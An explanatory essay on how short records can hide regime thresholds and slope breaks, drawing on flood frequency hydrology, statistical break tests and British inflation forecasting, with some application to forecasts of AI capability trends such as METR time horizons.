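# Extrapolating trends from short records past thresholds not yet observed

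## What is a regime threshold, and how can a short record hide one?

Extrapolation means fitting a relation on one range of data and using it to predict outside that range. Engineers extrapolate when they design a dam for a flood larger than any that the river's gauge has recorded. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) do the same when they extend a few years of test results into the next decade. Both assume that whatever produced the record will keep operating beyond it. Some systems break that assumption because they behave one way while an underlying quantity stays low and another way once it passes a certain level. If a short record contains only the first kind of behaviour, the fitted line can match every observation and still predict badly.

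Dry soil absorbs much of the rain that falls on it, but if the soil is already saturated, most of a new storm's rain may run straight into streams. In this example, the amount of water stored in the soil is the *driver*, the quantity whose level determines which mechanism operates. A *regime* is a range of conditions within which the same mechanism produces the outcome, and a *threshold* is the level of the driver at which one regime gives way to another. The change can be abrupt or gradual. Struthers and Sivapalan (2007), in *A conceptual investigation of process controls upon flood frequency*, found both kinds in a simulated river catchment (an area of land that drains to one point).

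A *trend* is the direction and rate of change in a quantity, ignoring the scatter of individual observations. A *slope break* is a lasting change in a trend's steepness. Crossing a threshold can cause one, though extrapolations also fail for other reasons. In 1999, two economists predicted in *Dow 36,000* that American share prices would soar, shortly before the dot-com bubble burst. *Generalizing from One Trend*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the book as a warning against forecasts based on a single trend. A commenter replied that simple trend projection had done better than pundits in research by Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. If that is right, extrapolation is often the best method available, and it is useful to ask what a particular trend depends on.

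### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal differences. On a logarithmic axis they represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 8 to 16. A quantity that starts at *y*₀ and doubles every *d* months follows

*y*(*t*) = *y*₀ · 2^(*t*/*d*), or equivalently log₂ *y*(*t*) = log₂ *y*₀ + *t*/*d*.

The second form is a straight line with slope 1/*d*, so a constant doubling time gives a straight trend on a logarithmic axis, and a shorter doubling time gives a steeper one. A quantity that is 1 today reaches 16 after 28 months if it doubles every seven months, and 128 if it doubles every four. The second forecast is eight times as large as the first, although its line is only 1.75 times as steep.

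METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their capability by *time horizon*, the length of task a system can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper introducing the measure, reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and may have grown faster from 2024.

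The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into one score per model. A score means little alone because the units are arbitrary, but the scale is linear, so a change in the slope of scores over time indicates faster or slower progress.

Whether a trend looks straight depends on the scale, so anyone who claims a slope break has to specify the scale. A series that rises by equal amounts, such as 10, 20, 30, 40, is straight on an ordinary axis and flattens on a logarithmic one. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so steady progress in points would have appeared as exponential growth in hours.

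### Slope breaks and their look-alikes

An outlier is a single unusual observation, after which the old trend continues. A jump in level moves all later observations up or down but leaves the slope unchanged. In gradual saturation, the trend flattens as the quantity approaches a ceiling, with no particular date at which the slope changes. The invented readings below count doublings since the start for a quantity that initially doubles once per period.

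| Pattern | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken trend | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Outlier | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Jump in level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Slope break | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Gradual saturation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 |

At period 4 the outlier, the jump and the slope break all give a reading of 6, so nobody could tell them apart then. By period 7, however, the quantity is 4 times above the original trend after the jump and 256 times above it after the slope break. In this noise-free example, one more reading separates the three. Real readings scatter, so an analyst needs several more, and statistical tests for breaks help to judge how many.

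A change in the measuring instrument can imitate any of these patterns. In March 2026 METR corrected a regularization mistake (an error in the statistical fitting), which changed its measurements even though the AI systems had not changed, according to the update log of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A test that has become too easy also produces apparent saturation, because once scores approach 100% a wide range of abilities yields nearly the same result. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks could not give reliable readings above 16 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer.

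A break at a single date is a simplification. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, proposes a way to detect rapid accelerations and works through a scenario with one breakpoint. Epoch AI has since acknowledged that real accelerations might be more continuous and would need other methods. A recent claim that the slope has changed is also based on averages before and after a chosen date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for the AI company Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

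### The chance that a record contains a crossing

Hydrologists describe rare events by their *return period*, the average time between events at least as large as a given size. An event with a return period of *T* years has a probability of 1/*T* in any one year. A year passes without it with probability 1 − 1/*T*. If the years are independent, *n* years in a row pass without it with probability (1 − 1/*T*)^*n*, so the probability that a record of *n* years contains at least one such event is

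1 − (1 − 1/*T*)^*n*.

A 30-year record has about a 26% chance of containing a 100-year event. The US Geological Survey (USGS) gives the same figure in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* for a house on a floodplain over the life of a mortgage. Ventura County Public Works' *Frequently Asked Questions on Flood Statistics* uses the formula to get 39.5% for a flood control project with a 50-year life. Even a 100-year record has only a 63% chance of containing a 100-year event, and raising the chance to 95% takes about 300 years of records.

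If a river crosses a threshold once a century on average, about three out of four 30-year records will contain no trace of the regime beyond it. An analyst who sees no crossing in 30 years can reasonably dismiss a threshold crossed once a decade, because only about 4% of records that long would miss it. The same record is very weak evidence against a threshold crossed once a century.

Even when a record includes a threshold crossing, the crossing can be hard to recognize. The chance of exactly one 100-year event in 30 years is about 22%, and the chance of two or more is below 4%. Most records that include the second regime therefore contain only one extreme value from it, which looks like an outlier. An analyst who discards that value loses the only observation of the regime that produces the largest floods. Even if the analyst keeps it, the new slope has to be estimated from a single point.

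Threshold crossings are also irregularly spaced. In a 98-year record of the Embarras River in Illinois, USGS found gaps of 4 to 28 years between floods larger than the "10-year" size. Because of this irregularity, new data may make an estimate outdated within a few years, as the US federal *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency* (Interagency Advisory Committee on Water Data, 1982) warns.

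### Drivers that fluctuate and drivers that drift

The formula suits a driver that fluctuates. Soil water rises in wet weather and falls afterwards, so it crosses the threshold now and then and comes back. A longer record captures more of these crossings, and when the local record is short, hydrologists can also use records from similar catchments. Ten catchments with 30 years of data each would together have about a 95% chance of containing at least one 100-year event if their floods were independent. Neighbouring rivers share storms, which lowers that chance, and the additional records help only if the catchments respond alike.

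Other drivers drift steadily in one direction. The relevant example is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model, which developers have kept increasing from one generation of leading models to the next. If a threshold lies above the largest training run so far, the record cannot contain a crossing. Earlier data would only add smaller runs, and more data from the same years, including other developers' runs, would only fill in a range that forecasters have already seen. Such a driver has no return period to put into the formula, because the probability of having crossed is zero until the driver reaches the threshold, and the new regime persists if the driver stays above it.

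Standard flood statistics, as Struthers and Sivapalan explain, assume *homogeneity*, meaning that all flood peaks are independent and come from one probability distribution, and *stationarity*, meaning that this distribution does not change over time. Rare crossings by a fluctuating driver violate homogeneity because different mechanisms produce different parts of the frequency curve, even though the curve can stay the same from decade to decade. A drifting driver also violates stationarity. Struthers and Sivapalan point out that the return period of a given flood then has no fixed value and loses its traditional meaning.

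Where the slope break appears also depends on whether the driver fluctuates or drifts. If it fluctuates, a plot of floods over time may show only an occasional very large flood, and the break becomes visible only when hydrologists plot flood size against return period. If it drifts, the break can appear in the time series itself once the driver has passed the threshold.

This division depends on how the driver behaves, whatever the field of study, so rivers are not always on the fluctuating side. Dams and urban development can permanently change how a catchment turns rain into floods, and USGS cautions that what was once a "100-year flood" may no longer be one.

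### Why a good fit cannot settle the matter

Let *f*(*t*) be a curve that fits all observations up to the present date *t*₀, and let *g*(*t*) be a second curve that equals *f*(*t*) up to *t*₀ and *f*(*t*) + *c*(*t* − *t*₀) afterwards, where *c* is any nonzero number. The two curves have identical errors at every observed point, so any measure of fit that depends only on those errors rates them equally. Each choice of *c* predicts different future values. In Bayesian terms, the observations are equally probable under both curves, so they do not change the odds between them. The five patterns in the table of invented readings are another example, since they all agree through period 3.

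The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem with the word "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain future time and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue. The same evidence therefore supports two incompatible predictions, that an emerald first examined after that time will be green and that it will be blue. Goodman answered, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, that people favour "green" because it is better *entrenched*, meaning that they have used it in many more past predictions.

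Information from outside the fitted record can make one continuation far more credible than another. Soil filling with water is a well-understood reason for floods to change character, whereas nobody knows of a mechanism that would turn emeralds blue on a particular date. A forecaster who prefers the straight line because it is simpler is also relying on something other than the fit. The ambiguity may be temporary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* separates cases where present evidence cannot decide between theories from cases where no possible evidence could. Thresholds are usually the first kind, because observations from beyond the threshold could decide the question, but a dam's designers need an answer before those observations exist.

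Error bars do not account for a second regime if it is missing from both the record and the general form of curve the analyst chose. USGS gives a 90% range of 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second for the 100-year flood on the Big Piney River in Missouri. A range like this ordinarily expresses uncertainty about the curve after the analyst has chosen its general form.

Curves that differ slightly over the observed range are nearly as hard to tell apart as curves that agree exactly. A logistic curve rises in an S shape towards a ceiling, and at first it closely resembles an exponential. When the logistic has reached 1% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only about 1% higher. At 10% of the ceiling the gap is 11%, which ordinary scatter can easily hide. METR found that an exponential fitted its time horizons for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight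 line or a hyperbola, so data can rule out curves that diverge within the record. It rejected the logistic because it had seen no sign of slowing, and noted that small differences in such data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The lack of slowing is good evidence against a ceiling close to the values already observed, but weak evidence against one a hundred times higher.

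## How does a threshold bend a flood frequency curve?

A flood frequency curve shows how large a flood to expect at each return period. Hydrologists usually build it from the highest flow of each year. They rank these annual floods from largest to smallest and give the flood of rank *m* in a record of *n* years a return period of about

*T* = (*n* + 1)/*m*.

In a 30-year record, the largest flood gets a return period of 31 years and the second largest 15.5 years. Each flood becomes a point on a chart, with its size on the vertical axis and its return period on a roughly logarithmic horizontal axis.

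The points stop at a return period of about the length of the record, and engineers need the curve well beyond that. They choose a family of probability distributions, adjust its parameters until the curve follows the points, and read off the flood at the return period they want. The US government's standard choice is the log-Pearson type III distribution, whose three parameters describe the average, spread and skew of the logarithms of the floods. A common alternative is the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which follows from probability theory for the largest of many independent values from a single source.

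Safety rules for the Pueblo Dam in Colorado require that floods overtop it no more than about once in 400,000 years, so the flood frequency curve has to extend far beyond the record. Roop-Eckart, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Mixed Distribution Statistical Flood Frequency Models on Dam Safety Assessments*, used an 81-year gauge record, three older floods from historical accounts and one estimate for a prehistoric flood. Snowmelt causes many of the smaller annual peaks at Pueblo and summer rainstorms cause most of the larger ones, with the changeover at a return period of about 11 years. A mixture of two GEV distributions fitted the data better than any single distribution they tried, and it raised the estimated risk of overtopping. An earlier study, which simulated the river's response to extreme storms, had concluded that the dam met the standard, so the assessments conflict.

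### A catchment as a bucket

At Pueblo the two mechanisms come from the weather. A single kind of storm can also cause floods by two mechanisms if the catchment's soil sometimes fills with water. To isolate this effect, Struthers and Sivapalan simulated a catchment simple enough that they knew every process in it.

They first simulated random rainfall. For each storm, the computer drew a duration, an average intensity and the length of the following dry spell, each from an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. Another random procedure then divided the storm's rain into heavier and lighter hours. In the runs that tested soil storage, the average storm lasted 10 hours at 1 mm of rain per hour, and the average dry spell lasted 100 hours, which gives about 80 storms a year.

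The catchment is a single bucket holding *S* millimetres of water, and it has two thresholds. The lower one is field capacity, *S*_fc, the amount of water that soil can hold against gravity. Above it, water seeps slowly through the ground to the stream at a rate of

*q*_slow = (*S* − *S*_fc)/*t*_c.

Here *t*_c is the catchment's response time, 100 hours in these runs. Below field capacity *q*_slow is zero. The upper threshold is the bucket's total capacity, *S*_b. When *S* reaches *S*_b, the soil has no room for more rain, and whatever the slow flow cannot carry runs off over the surface:

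*q*_fast = *i* − *q*_slow,

where *i* is the rainfall intensity. Surface runoff is zero whenever the bucket has room or the slow flow can carry all the rain. Storage changes according to

d*S*/d*t* = *i* − *q*_slow − *q*_fast during a storm, and

d*S*/d*t* = −*e* − *q*_slow between storms,

where *e* is the rate of evaporation. Evaporation proceeds at a constant rate above field capacity and slows in proportion to *S* below it.

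While the bucket has room, the stream receives only the slow flow, which can never exceed (*S*_b − *S*_fc)/*t*_c, however hard it rains. Once the bucket is full, the slow and fast flows add up to the rainfall rate, *i*. With a capacity of 200 mm and the study's other settings, which imply a field capacity of 100 mm, the limit on the slow flow is 1 mm per hour. An hour with 20 mm of rain therefore produces a flow of less than 1 mm per hour if the bucket still has 30 mm of room, and 20 mm per hour if it is full.

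These values come from solving the equations for the three finite capacities that Struthers and Sivapalan compared. The last column assumes steady rain on soil that starts at field capacity.

| Total capacity | Room above field capacity | Highest possible slow flow | Rain needed to fill the bucket in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 mm | 50 mm | 0.5 mm per hour | 53 mm |
| 200 mm | 100 mm | 1 mm per hour | 105 mm |
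| 300 mm | 200 mm | 2 mm per hour | 210 mm |

An average storm brings only 10 mm, so even the smallest bucket fills rarely.

### Where the break falls

Struthers and Sivapalan simulated 1,000 years with each version and recorded the highest hourly flow of every year. Each run gave them about ten annual floods at least as large as the 100-year flood, so they could plot that flood directly instead of extrapolating.

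At short return periods, the curves for the 150, 200 and 300 mm buckets matched the curve for a bucket of unlimited capacity. Each then broke sharply upward, the 150 mm curve at the shortest return period and the 300 mm curve at the longest. Hydrologists call this break a *step change* or a *flood divide*. The floods before the break do not depend on *S*_b, so no statistical method can recover *S*_b from them, and the best-fitting curve for those floods describes a catchment that never fills.

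The curve has four regions. The first, at the shortest return periods, represents dry years, when evaporation keeps the soil near or below field capacity and the largest flood of the year is tiny or absent. As years get wetter, the curve passes gradually into the second region, where slow subsurface flow produces the annual flood. The third region begins at the break. The bucket now fills in some years, but usually not during the year's most intense rain, so floods grow steeply with return period but remain well below the rainfall peaks. In the fourth region, the heaviest rain falls on a full bucket and the flood curve joins the rainfall curve. It cannot rise above the rainfall curve because no more water can run off than falls. The steep slope just after the break is also a poor guide to the most extreme floods, because extending it far enough would predict floods larger than the rain could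 supply.

The break in the curve can fall at a longer return period than the average interval between saturation events (when the bucket fills), because these events cluster. After a 200 mm bucket fills, a dry day leaves about 74 of the 100 mm above field capacity still in the soil. It then takes only 34 mm of steady rain over the next 10 hours to refill the bucket, compared with 105 mm from field capacity. The flood frequency curve uses one flood per year, so several saturation events in one wet season count once. If the bucket fills 60 times in 1,000 years but only in 20 separate years, the average interval between events is about 17 years, but the break appears at about 50 years.

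Parts of a real catchment fill at different times. When Struthers and Sivapalan let soil depth vary, shallow areas saturated in ordinary years and the abrupt break in the curve became a smooth rise. Their simulated soil thinned steadily towards the stream, which exaggerated the smoothing because it left out surface water that runs downhill and soaks into unsaturated soil. They also found that having a wet season and a dry season moves the break to shorter return periods. The simulation thus shows that a storage threshold can bend the curve, but how sharply the curve bends for a particular river depends on how evenly soil storage is distributed across its catchment.

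### From artificial catchments to real ones

Two destructive floods occurred near Esperance in Western Australia within a decade. Each followed a pair of storms, and the damage came with the second, much smaller storm, presumably because the first had used up the available storage. Kusumastuti, Struthers and colleagues (2007) began with these floods in *Threshold effects in catchment storm response and the occurrence and magnitude of flood events*. Their record was too short to study the catchment directly, so they simulated a hypothetical one with similar soil and climate. They could not check the model against measurements.

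One study compared four models, adding one feature at a time. The first has no threshold, the second adds field capacity, the third adds a limit on total storage, and the fourth makes the subsurface flow nonlinear. The upward break in the flood frequency curve appeared only in the third and fourth models, which links it to the limit on storage. With 150 mm of storage, the break came at a return period of about 40 years, and with 400 mm, at about 500 years. About 0.035% of ordinary storms filled the 150 mm store. At roughly 80 storms a year, that is one saturation event every 36 years, close to the 40-year return period of the break.

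Tropical cyclones reach the area only once every seven or eight years, in summer, when the soil is dry, but 12% of them brought enough rain to fill the 150 mm bucket. Adding cyclones to the simulation moved the first break to a shorter return period. If the rain within each storm was very uneven, the curve broke again at long return periods. So one catchment's curve can have more than one break, and a record long enough to contain the first may still be too short for the next.

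Evidence more firmly based on fieldwork comes from the Austrian Alps. Rogger, Kohl and colleagues (2012), in *Ein Beitrag zur Harmonisierung von deterministischen und statistischen Methoden zur Bestimmung von Hochwasserdurchflüssen*, studied ten catchments in Tyrol of 4 to 98 square kilometres, each with at least 20 years of flow measurements. They used geological maps, aerial photographs and visits on foot to identify where water runs off over rock or wet ground, where it seeps through shallow soil and where it sinks deep into loose debris. From this they set the storage in a model that divides each catchment into squares 200 metres on a side. They checked the model against the measured flows and ran it on 10,000 years of simulated rain.

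In one of the ten catchments, the Weerbach, the curve turned sharply upward at a return period of about 30 years. At that point storage ran out in many areas, and the area contributing to the flood grew abruptly. The Wattenbach and the Navisbach behaved similarly. This effect could make the simulated 100-year flood as much as 40% larger than the estimate from ordinary flood statistics. The other seven catchments had no such threshold, although in some of them the simulation also gave larger floods than the statistics did.

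The 40% is a difference between two estimates, because nobody has observed the true 100-year flood in these valleys. The simulation deserves more trust than a curve with an arbitrary kink, because the storage that produces its break is based on fieldwork. Simulations can also overestimate floods. In her dissertation, *Extreme flood estimation and runoff processes in alpine catchments*, Rogger (2013) found that some of the design storms published for Austria, which engineers feed into such models, were considerably larger than local rainfall data supported and led to such overestimates.

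### Measuring the size of a break

How sharp a bend looks depends on the chart's proportions, so comparing catchments requires a number. Rogger, Viglione and colleagues introduced such a measure in 2013 and summarise it in *Step changes in the flood frequency curve* (2014). Let *Q* be the size of the flood and *x* = log₁₀ *T* the logarithm of its return period. The slope of the curve is d*Q*/d*x*, and its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is d²*Q*/d*x*². A straight stretch has zero curvature. The maximum curvature measures the size of the break, and the return period at which it occurs gives the location. Taking a second derivative magnifies any scatter in the points, so the measure suits long simulations better than short records.

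They applied the measure to a hypothetical catchment with one area that is always saturated and another that saturates only when a storm brings more than a certain volume of rain. The break grew with the size of the second area. It shrank if soil wetness at the start of storms varied a lot, because the catchment then sometimes crossed the threshold in moderate storms and sometimes only in extreme ones. Uneven storage across the area also reduced the break, which agrees with what Struthers and Sivapalan found for variable soil depth.

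The break fell at nearly the same return period as the rainfall needed to exceed the threshold. On a poster about the study, Rogger and colleagues compared thresholds of about 66, 119 and 176 mm of rain, which storms exceed once in 5, 50 and 500 years. A hydrologist who knows how much water the soil can absorb, and how often that much rain falls, can therefore estimate where the break lies before it appears in the flood record. The result holds only for catchments of this type, in which surface runoff comes from saturated soil and the two areas are clearly separate.

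### When a step is only chance

The largest flood in a 30-year record is plotted at a return period of 31 years, whatever its true return period. About 14% of 30-year records contain at least one 200-year flood, which then sits at the right-hand end of the chart, far above a curve through the other points. The chart appears to bend upward even if a single mechanism produced every flood. Rogger, Komma and colleagues (2011), in *Step changes in the flood frequency curve*, therefore caution that a bend shown by only one or a few events may reflect only uncertainty about their return periods. They take a bend seriously as a possible threshold effect when more points show it.

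A third explanation is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are much more likely than in a bell-shaped curve. A river with such floods will occasionally produce one much larger than the rest, even without a threshold. Wang, Merz and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring heavy tails of flood distributions through hydrograph recession analysis*, name unrecognised heavy tails as a common reason people underestimate rare floods, and note that limited records make these tails hard to identify.

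Longer records help to distinguish between these explanations. *Prediction of Extraordinarily High Floods Emerging From Heterogeneous Flow* (Mushtaq, 2023) reports that past studies have found more flood divides as the data series get longer. Chance alone would not obviously produce that pattern. A 300-year record has the same 14% chance of containing a 2,000-year flood as a 30-year record has of containing a 200-year flood, so apparent steps from misplaced points should be about equally common at every length, if the detection method's false-alarm rate does not change with length. Rare thresholds and heavy tails both appear in more records as the records grow, so the count of flood divides alone cannot distinguish between them.

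Miniussi, Merz and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying discontinuities of flood frequency curves*, tested for steps more systematically. They wrote an automated procedure to detect flood divides, instead of judging charts by eye, and applied it to many rivers in the United States and Germany. They ran the same procedure on curves from PHEV, a physically based model of river flow that takes its parameters from the river's everyday behaviour. A divide in the observed floods is less likely to be due to chance if the model also predicts it.

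The model and the observations often agreed in summer and autumn. In winter and spring, the model tended to predict divides that the observations did not show. Miniussi and colleagues attribute this to the steadier flows of those seasons, which make relatively large floods less likely. Some of these extra divides may be false alarms and others may be real, but we can't tell which from the observations because the records are too short to include the floods that would reveal a real divide.

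To get around this, they took the cases in which both the observations and the model showed a divide, removed the highest floods from the record, and repeated the analysis. The observed curve could now look smooth, as it would have to an analyst working before those floods occurred. The model still indicated a divide in most cases. This is good evidence that a smooth curve from a short record can hide a real divide, and that the divide leaves some trace in the rest of the river's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model is reliable for a river whose curve is unknown. The model had already been right about every river in the experiment, so the experiment could not measure how often the model predicts divides that do not exist.

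An engineer with a short record can underestimate or overestimate how often rare cyclones cause floods, as Kusumastuti and colleagues point out. If the record contains no such flood, the fitted curve makes these floods look rarer than they are, and a dam designed from it may be too low. If the record happens to contain one, the flood looks more common than it is, because a flood in a 30-year record cannot be plotted at a return period much longer than 30 years.

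## Can statistics reveal a slope break before it happens, or soon after?

Rogger and colleagues could look for a flood threshold in the ground, because the storage that causes it lies in soil and loose rock. Many forecasters have only a series of past values, and they want to know whether they can use it to predict a change in slope, or at least to detect one soon after it happens.

### What a prediction interval leaves out

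A forecaster who fits a straight line to *n* points can attach a 95% prediction interval to a new observation at *x*₀:

*ŷ*(*x*₀) ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x*₀ − *x̄*)²/Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²).

Here *ŷ*(*x*₀) is the height of the line at *x*₀, *x̄* is the average of the observed *x* values, *s* is the estimated scatter of the points around the line, and *t* is a multiplier that depends on the number of points (2.31 for ten). Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the new observation, 1/*n* for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further *x*₀ lies from the data.

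For ten points at *x* = 1 to 10, with *s* equal to the true noise, σ, the interval is about ±2.8σ at *x* = 11 and ±4.4σ at *x* = 20. It widens with distance, but all three terms assume that the same line still holds at 20. If the slope increases once, by σ per step, at *x* = 12, the outcome at *x* = 20 is on average 8σ above the old line, and the interval misses it more than nine times in ten.

More data from the same range would not help. With a hundred points spread evenly between 1 and 10, the interval at *x* = 20 narrows to about ±2.3σ, but the expected miss is still 8σ. A forecaster can widen the interval by assigning a probability to future breaks, but must base that probability on something other than the fit.

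Castle, Hendry and Miller, in *Econometric forecasting of climate change*, divide the global sea-level record since 1880 into thirds and fit a line to each. Each line is steeper than the one before, so a forecaster who extended the trend in 1925 would have badly underestimated the later rise.

### Tests need data on both sides

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. The analyst fits one line to the whole record and adds up the squared errors, *S*_all. She then fits separate lines to the data before and after the suspected date, which gives *S*₁ and *S*₂, and calculates

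*F* = [(*S*_all − *S*₁ − *S*₂)/2] / [(*S*₁ + *S*₂)/(*n* − 4)].

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Chow's *F* divides the improvement in fit for each of the two extra parameters by the ordinary scatter. A large *F* is evidence of a break. With only two observations after the date, the second line passes exactly through both, however noisy they are. Chow therefore added a version for very short second periods, which tests whether the new points lie further from the old line than scatter can explain. This version needs only one new point, but a significant result could mean an outlier, a jump in level or a new slope.

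Analysts rarely know the date of a break in advance. Richard Quandt proposed, also in 1960, that they calculate the statistic for every possible date and take the largest. Searching many dates makes a high value more likely by chance, so the usual critical values are too low. Donald Andrews worked out suitable ones in 1993. For a single coefficient in a large sample, the value needed for significance at the 5% level is about 3.8 if the date is known and almost 9 if the analyst searches the middle 70% of the record.

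The search leaves out the ends of the record because lines fitted to a handful of points are erratic, and without this trimming the critical values would grow without limit. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks and also set a minimum length for each segment. Their method needs at least ten observations on either side of a break to date it, according to *On predictability of ultra short AR(1) sequences* (Dokuchaev and Hin, 2016). With annual data, that means waiting a decade. These methods therefore can't find a break in the most recent part of the record, which matters most to a forecaster.

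Bruce Hansen's *threshold regression* locates the break by the level of the driver instead of by date. In his model, one line applies when the driver *q* is at or below some level γ, and another applies above it. The analyst tries the observed values of *q* as candidates for γ and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors. This helps when the driver fluctuates, as soil water does, because the analyst can pool all the wet days in the record even if they fell years apart. If the driver has drifted upward but never crossed the threshold, none of the observed values of *q* is the right candidate, and there are no data from which to estimate the second line.

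### How quickly a new slope becomes visible

Suppose *m* equally spaced observations have arrived since the break, with independent noise σ. If the analyst fits a fresh line to them, the standard error of its slope (the typical size of the error caused by noise) is

σ · √(12/(*m*(*m*² − 1))),

which is close to 3.5σ/*m*^1.5 once *m* is more than a few. Doubling the number of points therefore cuts the error by a factor of about 2.8. Part of the gain comes from having more points, and the rest comes from their covering a longer span.

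An analyst can estimate the new slope more precisely if she knows when the break happened and where the old trend stood at that moment. The new line then starts from a known point, so only its slope is uncertain. The standard error falls to σ/√(1² + 2² + … + *m*²), which also shrinks roughly as 1/*m*^1.5 but starts much lower.

| Points after the break | Standard error, fresh line | Standard error, line joined to a known trend |
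|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41σ | 0.45σ |
| 3 | 0.71σ | 0.27σ |
| 5 | 0.32σ | 0.13σ |
| 10 | 0.11σ | 0.05σ |
| 20 | 0.04σ | 0.02σ |

In the earlier example the slope rose by σ per step. After three points, a fresh line gives an estimate of that change only 1.4 times its standard error, which is too small to count as proof. The joined line gives a ratio of 3.7. An analyst may therefore be able to detect a break after two or three observations, or may need five or more, depending heavily on what they assume about the old trend and the date of the break. The same arithmetic applies to claims of a recent break in AI capability, where few models have appeared since the supposed date.

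Some forecasters don't try to date the break. Dokuchaev and Hin, for example, simulated series of four to six values with a break at an unknown point and used a smoothing filter to forecast the next value. In one setting, the filter's typical error was 22% smaller than that of a standard model fitted to four values, but only 1% smaller with six. These series fluctuated around a fixed level and the forecasts reached only one step ahead, so the result offers little help with a long trend.

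### Detection after two or three errors

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, claim that a forecaster can recognize a new trend after two or three periods and use it. The forecaster starts by forecasting one period ahead from an established trend. If the forecast misses badly, she adds an *impulse indicator*, a term that absorbs the error at that date and leaves the estimated trend unchanged. She then forecasts the next period from the old trend.

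The second error helps identify the cause. It is small after an outlier, about as large as the first after a jump in level, and larger after a slope break. After two or three growing errors of the same sign, the forecaster tries replacing the indicators with a new trend. If the indicators are no longer significant, the new trend accounts for the errors. She chooses between a straight line and a logarithmic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. She also checks whether a jump in level would be enough to explain the errors.

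Castle and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated series with 80 observations before the break, repeating each case 10,000 times. A slope change of at least 4σ per period produced a significant error at the first new observation more than 90% of the time, and a change of at least 2σ did so at the second. By the fourth or fifth observation, the procedure could detect breaks of almost any size.

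Those multiples of σ are large in practice. The simulations used noise of 2.5%, which Castle and colleagues describe as similar to the noise in British GDP. In such a series, a break can be detected at the second observation only if annual growth changes by about 5 percentage points. A change of 1 point would matter a great deal to a finance ministry but takes much longer to detect.

#### British inflation, 2021–24

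Their main evidence from real data is British consumer prices. They fitted a trend to the logarithm of the monthly price index from January 2010 to March 2021, allowing for ten earlier shifts found by an automatic search. By March 2021 the trend was rising by 0.85% a year, and prices typically differed from the fitted values by 0.2%. In April 2021 the index was about 0.7% above the forecast, and the forecast for May failed as well. A logarithmic trend beginning in April accounted for both errors and then predicted prices to September with a typical error of 0.15%.

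Castle and colleagues added a second trend to capture a new break after errors in October and November 2021, and a third after errors in April and May 2022, following Russia's invasion of Ukraine. With the third trend added, forecasts of the price level had a typical error of 0.47% over the 16 months to September 2023. The forecasts also reproduced the peak in annual inflation and the first eight falls after it. Castle and colleagues acknowledge that part of this success is arithmetic. Annual inflation compares prices with those of a year earlier, so it drops when a burst of price rises becomes part of the earlier year's figure. They estimated a fourth break, which turned the trend down in October 2023, from a single large error.

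Over three years the method made seven large errors, whereas an uncorrected trend would have stayed wrong for months at a time. But Castle and colleagues ran the exercise afterwards, knowing that inflation had surged, and made choices that a forecaster in 2021 might have made differently. For example, they dated the second break to August, two months before the first significant error, after looking at a chart of the forecasts. The best evidence that the results don't depend on hindsight is limited to April to August 2024. Data for those months arrived after they had completed an earlier account of the work, and the last model predicted inflation with a typical error of 0.43 percentage points, mostly on the low side.

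Detecting a break does not reveal what caused it. An earlier version of the study, *Forecasting UK Inflation over 2021–2024* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2025), gives three possible explanations for the accuracy of the 16-month forecast, which was made before most of the Bank of England's interest-rate increases. Rate rises may act slowly and weakly, global energy prices may have driven the surge, or the rate rises may have slowed inflation by an amount that happened to match the forecast. Each explanation implies a different future for the trend, and the price series alone is not enough to determine which is correct.

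#### False alarms

Castle and colleagues used a 1% significance level, and in simulations without a break about 1% of the indicators were significant by chance. A forecaster who runs such a test every month for five years has about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. If she waits for a second significant error of the same sign, the false alarm rate falls to about one month in 20,000. But the British model's errors showed signs of correlation from month to month, and positive correlation makes a second error of the same sign more likely.

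The chance that an alarm is real depends on how common breaks are. Suppose the test catches 90% of real breaks and raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet periods. If breaks are as frequent as the ten shifts the search found in 135 months of British prices, about 88% of alarms would be real. If a series breaks only once in 100 periods, fewer than half of the alarms would be real. British inflation was a favourable case because its breaks were frequent and large relative to the noise.

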